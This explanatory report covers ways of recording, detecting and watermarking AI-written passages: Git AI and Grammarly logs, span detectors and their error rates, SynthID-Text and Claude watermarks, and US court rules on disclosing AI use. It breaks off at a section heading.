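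Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records who wrote which lines while an AI agent works on the code. Just before the agent edits a file, the extension saves a checkpoint and attributes all changes since the previous one to a person. Just after the edit, it saves another checkpoint and attributes the changes from that edit to the agent. When the programmer commits the code, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note that links each AI-written line to the session that produced it. Because the agents report which lines they wrote, Git AI never guesses from the finished code.

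These tools differ in what they do when a person edits a line that an AI system wrote:

| Tool | Treatment of the edited line |
|---|---|
| `git blame` | Assigns it to the person's commit |
| Agent Trace | Offers the label "mixed" for AI output that a person has edited |
| Git AI | Logs the person's change as human and records which AI lines people overrode |
| whogitit | Uses a separate label, "AIModified" |

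A sample commit summary in Git AI's *git-ai* documentation divides the work into 6% human, 2% mixed and 92% AI. The last tool in the table, whogitit, also has a separate label for code that existed before the AI system started work.

A "mixed" label avoids a false choice between human and AI, but it is broad. In Agent Trace, it applies both to AI code that a person edited and to human code that an AI system edited. The specification sets no minimum size for an edit, so a corrected typo and a complete rewrite could get the same label. It also lets each tool store the records anywhere and handle merged or rearranged commits in its own way.

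Line labels can also change or disappear for reasons unrelated to authorship. According to an older page of Git AI's documentation, automatic formatting could cause AI lines to be relabeled as human, and copied code lost its label. Git AI's current list of capabilities indicates that formatting no longer has this effect, but labels still don't carry over when someone renames a file with Git's own command. Agent Trace can track moved code by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text. But changing even one character normally produces a different hash, so this works only for passages that nobody has edited.

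The tools also make different kinds of mistakes. The method Git AI described for its first full release counted every change between checkpoints as human, so code pasted from a chatbot in a browser would look like the person's own work. Mesa, which makes a similar tool called Agent Blame, chose to miss some AI code to avoid mislabeling human work. That priority is sensible, but it makes a "human" label weaker evidence than an "AI" one.

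This approach suits code better than prose. Most lines of code are short, and programmers already save their work in commits. In a text file, a whole paragraph often occupies one line, so if someone corrects a comma, `git blame` shows them as the last editor of the whole paragraph. Tracking smaller units would help, but the software would then have to match words between versions, which introduces ambiguities.

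Companies also use these labels to evaluate coding agents. Git AI promotes its data as a way to measure how much AI-written code survives review and whether the agents are worth the money. In September 2026, OpenAI hired Git AI's founders, and Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) connects the move to proving the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some wrong labels are tolerable when a company is averaging over thousands of commits, but not when a student is accused of having a chatbot write one paragraph.

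### Carrying labels into published text

An editing tool's labels are of little use to readers if they disappear when the author publishes the document. Grammarly's report is a separate web page, so someone who reads the article as a PDF or on a news site does not see it. The company stores a shared report for 12 months, or less if the writer deletes their account, and the article may stay online after that.

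Weekly's proposed label for HTML, the language of web pages, would keep the information with the text, and an author could label even a single phrase by wrapping it in its own element. But the label has only four values, so an author would have to reduce the history of the clinic sentence to something like "AI-assisted", which would also fit a sentence in which a model corrected one comma. Copying the words into an email as plain text would remove the label.

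The IETF draft puts its disclosure in a header, a line of information that a web server sends before the page. A header is easier for software to read, and it works for files that aren't web pages. But it can't mark individual parts of a page, and browsers generally don't keep headers when someone saves a page. Neither proposal is an adopted web standard.

A third approach comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose standard attaches a signed history to a file. The standard is best known for images, where the history can show that a picture came from a camera or an AI system. Recent versions also cover plain text by encoding the history in invisible Unicode characters within the text.

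The signature lets software check who signed the text and whether anyone has changed it since. This is useful for a finished press release but awkward for a document that people are still editing, because changing one word makes the check fail until someone signs the new version. Software that strips unusual characters also removes the history. A valid signature doesn't show that the signer described the AI system's role truthfully.

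### Gaps in the log

A log covers only the places where it runs. Grammarly Authorship keeps its data on one device, so if a writer starts an essay on a laptop and continues on a library computer, the report from the library computer lists the earlier text as "unknown", even if they typed all of it. Grammarly's own editor also labels any text from outside it as "unknown". Grammarly warns that the history may become unreliable in Word documents after 20 pages, and many theses and most books are longer than that.

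Retyping is a bigger problem than text labeled "unknown" because it produces a wrong label. Someone can ask a chatbot for a paragraph on their phone and type the answer into a tracked document, and the log will count it as human because every character was typed. The log correctly records who typed the paragraph, but not who chose the words, which is what readers want to know.

Typing rhythm might show whether someone is copying text or composing it. People composing text tend to pause, go back and change their minds, while people copying it tend to type steadily from start to finish. Brafton, a marketing agency, lists "unnatural typing pattern" among the categories in Grammarly's report. But a writer copying out their own handwritten draft would also type steadily, and someone who wants to fool the software can add pauses and mistakes. A label inferred from typing rhythm is therefore a guess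 about behavior rather than a record of where the text came from.

Logs also expose much more than a reader needs to judge a document. Grammarly Authorship collects text the writer typed and then deleted, the names of websites they copied from, and their prompts to AI tools. Grammarly warns that other users of the same device may see this history, and recommends logging out on shared computers. A sentence deleted from a complaint about a manager could do more harm than anything in the version the writer sent.

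Siddiqui and colleagues raise a related concern about DraftMarks. Writers normally choose what to emphasize, but automatic marks can reveal hesitation, light revision or heavy use of AI without their consent. The researchers suggest that writers might need to hide or annotate some marks. Hiding marks would protect privacy, but readers could no longer assume that an unmarked passage never had any.

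### Keeping the log private

A writer could avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the log private and producing it only when someone has a reason to ask. An editor might request it after finding an invented citation, or a court might order a lawyer to produce the prompts behind a filing. Ordinary readers would see a clean document, and reviewers who regard process marks as extra work could ignore them.

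A private log also lets the author postpone choosing a labelling rule. Shading a paragraph commits the author to one rule before anyone knows what the reader will want to find out. With a complete log of the clinic sentence, an investigator could find the first author, the last editor and every AI edit. A teacher could use the same log to check whether a student wrote the first draft, and a fact-checker could use it to see whether a model changed a number.

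Grammarly Authorship already works partly this way. It stores data on the writer's device until they open a report, when the data is sent to Grammarly and kept for up to 24 hours. Writers can also share the report without the replay, which hides their deleted sentences but leaves the recipient with only colors and percentages.

A person who keeps a private log of their writing could delete it, edit it or produce only the sessions that help their case. Sending a hash of the log to a journal or timestamping service at the end of each session partly solves this. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but an investigator can later use it to check that the log hasn't changed. It can't show that the log was complete, or that the person wasn't retyping a chatbot's answer.

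The practice could also become less voluntary. If teachers or editors come to expect a log, a writer who doesn't have one may look guilty, even if they only switched computers or never turned tracking on. Grammarly deletes the stored history for Google Docs when a user clears the browsing data for that site, so an honest writer could lose the evidence by accident.

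## Can detectors find the AI-written passages in a finished text?

Often there is no log, so an editor who suspects AI use in a manuscript may turn to a detector. Determining whether AI helped write a document is difficult, and finding the passages it wrote is harder.

### From whole documents to spans

Detectors for whole documents mostly work in one of two ways. Some use a language model to measure how predictable the words are, since AI systems tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI text. Both combine weak evidence from hundreds of words into one result.

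The simplest way to find AI passages is to score each sentence separately, but a single sentence gives the detector little evidence. The final clinic sentence, for example, has only 16 words. Some detectors therefore use the neighboring text too. AdaLoc processes three sentences at a time, advances by one sentence, and averages the scores each sentence receives.

Other detectors label every word in order. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (Yin and Wang, 2025) tags each word as the beginning of an AI span, the inside of one, or human. Its model scores the tags as a sequence, so a word can't be tagged as inside a span that never began. The model also estimates how likely each word is to start or end a span, then combines these estimates with the tag scores to choose the spans and give each a confidence score.

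A detector can also look first for the points where authorship changes and then classify each stretch as human or AI. One such method compares the writing on either side of each possible boundary and picks the places where it differs most. Longer stretches give the classifier more text to judge. But if the detector misses a boundary, human and AI sentences end up in the same stretch, and some will be mislabeled.

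### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of labels a detector gets right. It can be misleading when one label is rare. If AI wrote 10 of 100 sentences, a detector that labels every sentence human-written is 90% accurate but finds none of the AI-written ones.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are AI, with recall, the share of AI sentences that the detector flags:

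F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose another detector flags 12 of the 100 sentences and is right about 6. It makes ten mistakes (six false alarms and four misses), so its accuracy is also 90%. But its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%, so its F1 is about 55%, compared with 0 for the detector that found nothing.

### Eight rounds of AI editing

OpAI-Bench shows how these scores change as human-written documents go through eight rounds of AI revision. Bsharat and colleagues used student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. In each round, models polished, paraphrased, restyled, compressed or expanded the selected sentences, including those that earlier rounds had changed.

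The table shows how two detectors performed on the student essays, in percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a general-purpose language model that the researchers asked to label each sentence. GigaCheck is a specialized detector that marks spans of text and was not trained on the benchmark.

| Version | Latest edit | Share of sentences edited by AI | Claude Haiku accuracy | Claude Haiku F1 | GigaCheck accuracy | GigaCheck F1 |
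|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Polish | 15 | 77.2 | 22.0 | 82.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25 | 74.7 | 45.5 | 74.2 | 19.0 |
| 3 | Style | 40 | 75.0 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 39.0 |
| 4 | Compress | 50 | 62.9 | 52.7 | 58.9 | 26.6 |
| 5 | Expand | 60 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 44.8 |
| 6 | Style | 75 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
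| 8 | Polish | 100 | 64.3 | 78.0 | 51.1 | 66.7 |

GigaCheck's accuracy falls by almost half while its F1 rises. Accuracy falls because GigaCheck misses much of the AI text, and those misses matter more as the amount of AI text grows. SeqXGPT is an extreme case. It consistently labeled nearly every essay sentence human, so its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 0.4% as the human sentences disappeared.

The rising F1 means that GigaCheck does better on the AI text specifically, but part of the rise comes automatically as the share of AI text grows. Flagging sentences by coin toss would give an F1 of about 23% when 15% of the sentences were AI-written, and 67% when all of them were, because false alarms would no longer be possible. GigaCheck's final F1 is no better than 67%, but it is still more useful than a coin toss because it flagged only about 1% of the original human text. The share of AI text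 it caught also rose from about 4% in version 1 to 51% in version 8.

Bsharat and colleagues conclude that mixed versions in the middle are often harder to classify than either the human original or the fully edited text. Both detectors' F1 scores dropped in version 4, when half of the sentences were AI. Claude Haiku's accuracy on the essays barely fits this pattern, at 62.9% in version 4 and 64.3% in version 8. On news articles, its accuracy fell in almost every round and ended at 27.3%.

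Compression also contributed to the drop in version 4. This was the only round in which the models compressed sentences, and follow-up tests found that compressed sentences were generally harder to detect than paraphrased or expanded ones at the same level of AI coverage. When the models made each version directly from the human original, the drop was smaller but did not disappear. A detector's score therefore depends on how much of the text the AI system changed, what kind of editing it did, and what happened in earlier rounds.

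Some whole-document detectors got worse as the AI system did more editing. Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word predictability, flagged 48.5% of the news articles as AI-edited after the first round but 23.9% after the last.

Detectors can do better than these scores. The general-purpose language models answered with little or no reasoning. Sentence detectors that the researchers trained on the benchmark were generally more stable, although their results still varied with the type of document and the model that edited it.

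### Short stretches in real documents

The edits in OpAI-Bench followed a fixed schedule, and no person revised the results. In *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 1,445 texts from CoAuthor's recorded sessions, in which people wrote with a GPT-3 system. They tested whether detectors could distinguish sentences written by the person, by the system and by both.

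The researchers measured the detectors' agreement with the true labels using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best sentence-by-sentence detector scored 0.40. Even when they supplied the exact points where authorship changed, the best score was only 0.52.

Frequent changes in authorship were a major difficulty. In 46.7% of the test texts, stretches with the same authorship averaged three sentences or fewer, and these texts had about 14 boundaries each. When detectors were given the true boundaries, the best score was 0.45 on these texts and 0.67 on texts whose stretches averaged more than six sentences.

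GPT-3 and the detectors in this test are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But Zeng and colleagues give two other reasons detection was difficult, which would also apply to newer systems. Writers chose the suggestions they liked, which may have favored sentences that already sounded human, and then edited some of them.

### Detectors trained for the task

The strongest evidence for detection comes from models trained on text similar to what they will later classify. Su and colleagues tested such models on HACo-Det, whose documents average about 3,900 words. On average, 36% of the text is AI-paraphrased.

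They trained DeBERTa, a language model designed for analyzing text, to label each word. Its F1 was 83.1% for words and 96.6% for sentences. Each figure is the average of the F1 scores for human and AI text, so neither is directly comparable with the OpAI-Bench scores. On the same measure, random guessing scored 43.3% for words, and the methods based on word statistics such as predictability scored between 37.5% and 50.1%.

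DeBERTa also performed fairly well on unfamiliar material. Its F1 for words was 77.6% to 83.0% on types of writing left out of its training, and 76.8% to 85.4% on text from AI systems left out of its training. It did much worse when Su and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another made with a different kind of revision. That is a serious problem for an editor who doesn't know how an author used AI.

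Yin and Wang report good results on scientific writing, where their model can learn how style normally differs between methods and discussion sections. On a dataset of 100,000 samples, its F1 score was 80.2% for AI text and 74.4% for complete spans.

Finding complete AI-written spans is harder than labeling words. *DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for mixed texts, including ones with misspellings and other changes meant to fool it. The best model labeled 98.3% of word fragments correctly but found only 45.8% of AI spans.

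The span test was also lenient. A predicted span counted as a match if the words it shared with the real one made up at least 30% of all the words covered by either. A detector that marked 100 words but started 50 words too late on a 100-word AI passage would pass, because the overlap would be 50/150, or 33%. Word scores can hide missed passages, because a detector that misses a ten-word AI insertion in a 1,000-word essay loses only one percentage point of accuracy, even if that was the only AI span.

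### Generating and editing leave different traces

Many detectors are trained on text that AI wrote from scratch. Shan and colleagues tested whether AI editing leaves the same traces as AI writing. They compared about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with their much larger set of AI-edited texts, using 14 stylistic features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

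AI-generated text had a consistent style across eight models and five types of writing. It used a higher proportion of different words (lexical diversity) than human text and used them more evenly (entropy). When AI systems edited human texts, lexical diversity rose only slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations, and entropy fell by 0.28. Because editing lowered entropy while generation raised it, edited text is not just a milder version of generated text.

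The table shows how accurately two methods told the kinds of text apart. One uses only the 14 features, and the other is EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues designed to measure AI editing. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparison | 14 stylistic features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 93.4% | 98.7% |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 93.2% | 77.6% |
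| Human or AI-edited | 69.8% | 93.1% |

With these features, it is easy to distinguish an edited text from a generated one but hard to distinguish it from human writing. EditLens recognizes edits much better, partly because it uses the words themselves. For example, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in edited texts as in human ones. But EditLens's scores are somewhat inflated, because Shan and colleagues set its cut-offs using the same texts they tested it on.

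It is less clear which stylistic feature best reveals editing. Shan and colleagues single out a large fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. But in their breakdown by type of edit, lexical density barely changes for grammar corrections and rises for every other type.

The style of generated text depends on the model. The 14 features distinguished human writing from the output of seven of the eight models with 92% to 99% accuracy, but from GPT-OSS 120B's output with only 79% accuracy.

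### Measuring how much AI edited

EditLens scores a text from 0 to 1 for how much AI was involved. Its developers trained it on human texts and AI-edited versions of them. They measured how much each edited version differed from its source, and the model learned to estimate this difference from the edited text alone, so it can be used without the original, which an editor or teacher usually doesn't have.

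Shan and colleagues used two cut-offs to divide the scores into three classes. The table shows the classes assigned to AI-edited texts, grouped by edit ratio.

| EditLens's verdict | Edit ratio 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.0% | 14.4% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| AI-edited | 42.0% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| AI-generated | 0.1% | 2.8% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% |

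The detector's score broadly follows the amount of editing. It classifies most of the texts with the lightest edits as human, which may be acceptable if the AI system only corrected spelling. It classifies nearly half of those with the heaviest edits as AI-generated, and a reader might reasonably do the same.

Detection results also depend on which model did the editing. EditLens classified 40.4% of texts edited by a Llama model as AI-generated, compared with 11.5% of those edited by GPT-OSS. Llama may have made heavier changes, or the score may partly reflect a model's style.

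For heavily co-edited text, it is often better to estimate how much the AI changed than to mark which passages it wrote. If an AI system has reworded every sentence in a paragraph, a score can describe the overall change without anyone having to decide whether the person or the AI wrote a particular phrase. The overall amount may also be easier to estimate. In HACo-Det, DeBERTa's estimate of the AI share of a document was off by less than two percentage points on average. A simple method based on word probabilities was off by only about 11 points, even though it was barely better than chance at identifying which words the AI wrote.

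But a single score doesn't show which passages AI wrote. A report that AI lightly polished throughout could get the same score as one that a person wrote alone except for a few generated paragraphs. If those paragraphs contain invented figures, a fact-checker needs to know where they are. Running EditLens on each paragraph could be a compromise, although each score would be based on less text.

A score also doesn't indicate whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. All the edited texts that Shan and colleagues used began as human writing, so their results don't show what a score of 0.5 would mean for a chatbot's draft that a person had spent a day rewriting.

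### False alarms in human writing

When Claude Haiku was used as a detector on the original student essays in OpAI-Bench, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of the human-written sentences as AI. At that rate, a teacher checking a 100-sentence essay that a student wrote without AI help would see about nine sentences flagged.

Suppose the essay also contains 15 AI-edited sentences and the detector finds 60% of them, as Claude Haiku did in version 3. It would correctly mark nine sentences and wrongly mark another nine, so half of the marked sentences would be the student's own.

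A stricter detector wrongly flags less human writing but usually misses more AI writing. The table compares five sentence detectors on the OpAI-Bench essays. None was trained on the benchmark.

| Detector | Human sentences wrongly flagged, per 100 | AI sentences missed in version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8 | 35.7% |
| AdaLoc | 14.9 | 70.2% |
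| GenAI-Sentence | 48.3 | 23.6% |

Even a low error rate per sentence adds up over a document. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human sentences and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 human sentences is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A single verdict on the whole document, with the same error rate, has only a 1% chance of a false alarm. In the test by Shan and colleagues, EditLens detected 76.0% of the AI-edited texts with false alarms limited to 1% of human texts.

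A detector's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of one another. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged about 47% of sentences in human-written scientific abstracts as AI-written, compared with 4% in government reports. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* argues that strict instructions, editorial rules and templates can make human writing look more like AI text. A scientist who follows a journal's style closely could therefore have many sentences wrongly flagged in one paper, while a more informal writer has none.

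The same study cites an audit of four detectors on 1,992 excerpts, in which open systems misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI. When the auditors limited false alarms to 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect AI text. Formatting can also affect the result. Removing only the emphasis markers from one text reversed a confident AI verdict.

Someone wrongly accused of using AI will have difficulty proving that they wrote a sentence themselves, especially if they kept no drafts. A detector's flag can give an editor a reason to ask about a passage or check its facts, but it is weak grounds for publishing a label that calls the passage AI-written.

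## What can a watermark show about an edited text?

A watermark gives a detector something definite to look for, so it doesn't have to judge a text by its style.

### How the mark gets into the words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. After "Patient visits to the clinic", a model might rate "fell" and "dropped" equally likely. A watermark replaces the random pick with one that still looks random but depends on a secret key held by the company that runs the model.

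Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a form of SynthID-Text to comply with European Union law. As Dathathri and colleagues set it up, the method has four steps:

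1. Software combines the key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same key and tokens.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them up. The candidate with the higher score wins each pair, and a random pick settles ties.
4. The winners meet in further rounds, with new scores each time. The last one left becomes the next token.

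Suppose there is only one round, between two candidates, and "fell" and "dropped" are equally likely. Half the time, both candidates are the same word, and the winner's average score is 0.5. The other half, the candidates differ, and at least one scores 1 three times out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. Overall, the chosen word averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key.

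Across many seeds, each word is still chosen half the time, so a reader doesn't notice the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference.

The mark is weaker when the model gives one word most of the probability. If "fell" had a probability of 95%, both candidates would usually be "fell" and the average score would be only about 0.52. If the probability were 100%, there would be no mark.

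A detector recalculates every score from the key and the words on the page, then averages the results. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. Human writing should average about 0.5, because the writer doesn't know which words get high scores under the key.

### How much text the test needs

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why length matters. Suppose each word scores 0 or 1, and the average score is 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.6 in marked text. Let *n* be the number of words in the text and *f* the share of words whose marks survive editing.

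The surviving marks raise the average score by 0.1 × *f*. In unmarked text, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 / √*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives

*z* = 0.2 × *f* × √*n*

which is how many standard deviations the text's score should be above that of unmarked text. The table assumes a cut-off of *z* = 2.33, which wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

| Text | Share of marks surviving | Expected *z* | Chance of detection |
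|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | All | 4.0 | 95% |
| 400 words | Half | 2.0 | 37% |
| 200 words | All | 2.8 | 69% |
| One 25-word sentence | All | 1.0 | 9% |

A detector would nearly always recognize the full 400-word text. But if it tested the text's 16 sentences one at a time, it would flag only one or two of them on average, even though the AI system wrote them all. Lowering the cut-off to *z* = 1 would catch half of the marked sentences, but it would also flag 16% of human-written ones.

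SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each word than this because it scores words in many rounds, but results for a real system are in a similar range. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain. With the false alarm rate set at about 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were much lower for mathematics because its wording is less flexible. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 words, or several sentences.

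Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, a guide for general readers, likewise says that a check for Claude's watermark can't reliably identify which sentence came from AI, because one sentence is usually too short.

### One edit disturbs several words

Changing a word removes that word's mark and also affects the test on the words after it. Each score depends on the previous four tokens, so if one of them changes, the detector calculates the wrong seed. The AI system's word is still there, but its score is now no better than chance. More generally, if each score depends on the previous *m* tokens, changing one token can affect *m* + 1 scores (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*).

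In the clinic example, an AI system polished a person's sentence, and the person then replaced "fell" with "dropped by a third":

> Patient visits to the clinic dropped by a third in March because the bridge was closed.

Suppose the AI system used a watermark and each word is one token. The four new words have no watermark. The next four, "in March because the", no longer match their seeds, because at least one of the four words before each is new. The test works again from "bridge" on.

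If the person also pasted the sentence into a report, its first four words now follow different text than they did in the chatbot's reply, so they no longer match either. Only "clinic" and "bridge was closed" still have a usable score. All four of these words were in the person's first draft, and "Patient visits to", which the AI system added, can no longer be tested. A watermark therefore can't replace the surviving-words rule, even with a perfect detector.

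Small changes affect the test much less in long texts. Ten separate corrections to a 400-word text would disturb at most 50 scores, which lowers *z* in the illustration from 4 to 3.5. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, points out that adding or deleting words disturbs the scores of only the next few tokens, not the rest of the document.

Heavier rewriting weakens the mark much more. According to the title of Rijo's article, detection in OpenAI's tests fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says it is arguable whether a text rewritten that much is still AI-generated.

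### What a mark on Claude's text means

According to Anthropic, a watermark can show only that Claude "was likely involved with the content at some point". It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. How strong the mark is depends on how many words Claude was free to choose, which varies by task:

| Task | Words Claude chooses | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and punctuation | A few corrections | Often too weak to detect |
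| Rewriting a person's draft | Many, depending on the request | Stronger the more Claude rewrites |
| Translating | All of them | Present throughout |
| Writing a factual passage | Fewer, since names and facts are fixed | Sparser |
| Writing code | Few, mostly in places such as comments | Weak |

A student who asks Claude to fix the commas in their own essay will probably get back a text with no detectable watermark, which is roughly what most people would want from proofreading. Heavier polishing is more likely to leave one. Axios warns in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that a communications team could add an AI watermark to its own press release just by having Claude tidy it.

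If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, the translation can carry as strong a watermark as a paper Claude wrote from a one-line prompt. Blopig's post argues that a journal that treated the watermark as evidence of ghostwriting would hurt researchers who are not native English speakers, because translation is the help they most legitimately need.

Conversely, if Claude suggests the central argument and the author writes it up in their own words, the text contains no watermark to detect.

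### Finding a marked passage in a longer document

Testing a whole document can miss a block of AI text because the human words around it dilute the signal. In the illustrative calculation, a 400-word marked passage has a *z* of 4 on its own. If that passage is part of an otherwise unmarked 4,000-word report, *f* is 0.1 and the whole report's *z* is only about 1.3.

The obvious remedy is to test parts of the document separately. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta with a detector that does this. The detector searches for non-overlapping stretches with unusually high scores, giving more weight to words where the model had several plausible options. It still detected the watermark with high confidence when the document was ten times as long as the marked text, while tests of the whole document failed.

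This is the best evidence that a watermark could support disclosure of which passages AI wrote. An editor with such a detector could find a few AI-written paragraphs in a long manuscript without the author's help, provided the paragraphs were long enough to test. Searching many passages creates more chances for a false alarm, so each one has to meet a stricter standard than a single passage chosen in advance.

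The search also works best when people leave the AI passages mostly alone. *TextSeal*'s example is AI-generated paragraphs pasted into a human essay, which is the case where ordinary span labels make the most sense. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) tests several methods for finding watermarked segments in mixed text and reports worse performance when human edits rise from 10% to 25%.

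Li and colleagues argue that it may be statistically impossible to locate each human or AI segment precisely, even when a text clearly contains a watermark. Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence that a watermark is present, even if no single signal is strong enough to show where it is.

### Who can run the test

When Anthropic explained its watermark in August 2026, it promised to offer a detection tool soon, but by early December the tool was available only in a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the organizations that can apply for access, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and some businesses that need to check their own output. A university might therefore get access, but an individual author who wants to check their own essay for a mark probably can't. Stellman (2026) made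 the same complaint in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

Google was already using the SynthID-Text watermark in its Gemini chatbot by 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add the textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. Rijo reports that business customers anywhere can turn it on for some models. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations because it is concerned that the detector could miss watermarks or raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

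More watermarks are likely. Search Engine Journal reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI joined Anthropic in signing the part of an EU code of practice that covers marking and detection by AI providers.

Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognize text from ChatGPT or Gemini. To check a manuscript thoroughly, an editor would need access to every company's detector, and they still couldn't identify text from a model that has no watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers.

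A negative result therefore shows very little about whether AI was used. The author may have written the text alone, used another company's model, or revised an AI draft until the watermark was too weak to detect. Short AI texts may also have no watermark, since the EU code exempts texts under 200 tokens, according to *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University commentary.

### The case for testing whole documents

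A positive result on a long document can be strong evidence that it contains watermarked text. Scores for unmarked text follow a known distribution, so the tester can calculate the cut-off for any chosen false-alarm rate. Writing style shouldn't affect that rate. A scientist's stiff, regular prose can mislead ordinary detectors, but there is no particular reason it would match the watermark's secret key.

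A watermark also stays in the text when someone copies it into an email or a PDF, which tends to remove process records and signed metadata. Detecting it doesn't depend on the author's memory or honesty, or on whether they had tracking turned on.

The calculated false-alarm rate is accurate only if the scores are independent. In tables, standard methods sections and reference lists, they aren't, because repeated phrases produce the same seeds. Blopig's post recommends measuring the error rate on real scientific writing before relying on the test, and asks whether Anthropic leaves repeated phrases out of the count, as SynthID does. People can also forge watermarks. The UNU commentary describes research in which attackers added some earlier watermarks to human-written text, with a success rate of over 80%. A positive result without other evidence would therefore be a poor basis for punishing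 someone.

Measuring how much of a document AI wrote is harder than detecting that AI was involved. In the illustrative calculation, an average score of 0.55 could mean that half the words still carry ordinary marks averaging 0.6, that a quarter carry stronger marks averaging 0.7, or that all of them carry weak marks because the subject left the model few choices. Li and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for one well-known watermark that gives each word a yes-or-no score. For watermarks with continuous scores, they show how much of the text still carries the mark can be estimated. They argue that this estimate is often more useful than a map of AI passages, for instance where a rule limits AI content to 10% of a legal brief.

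Watermarks could be even more informative about large collections of documents. Blopig's post suggests that someone with the key could estimate how many abstracts in a journal or field Claude had worked on. A keyed test would be largely unaffected by people picking up AI vocabulary, unlike the word counts that Holzwarth and colleagues used, but it would cover only one company's models.

For a single document, a watermark test may be most useful for checking an author's general statement about AI use. If an author says they wrote a 5,000-word report without AI and the test shows a strong watermark, an editor has good reason to ask for an explanation. If the author says Claude translated the report, the editor should expect that result.

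## What do courts ask lawyers to disclose?

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a filing in a US federal court already vouch for its facts and its account of the law. Chatbots can invent court decisions with convincing names and quotations, and some lawyers have cited them without looking them up. *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,500 such incidents worldwide by June 2026.

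Judges began to address AI-drafted filings in 2023 with standing orders, which apply to every case before a particular judge. Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* quotes the first order, from a judge in Texas. That order required lawyers to attest either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing, or that a human had checked any AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases".

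Within days, two other judges took different approaches. Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania told lawyers to disclose any use of AI "in a clear and plain factual statement", according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary*. Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade required them to identify every portion of text drafted with generative AI's help, according to Mondaq's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders*.

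Courts with AI rules require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, identify the passages it drafted, or certify that a person checked the content, and many rules combine two or all three. Other courts have decided they need no new rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, dropped its proposed rule in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026).

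### Disclosing that AI was used

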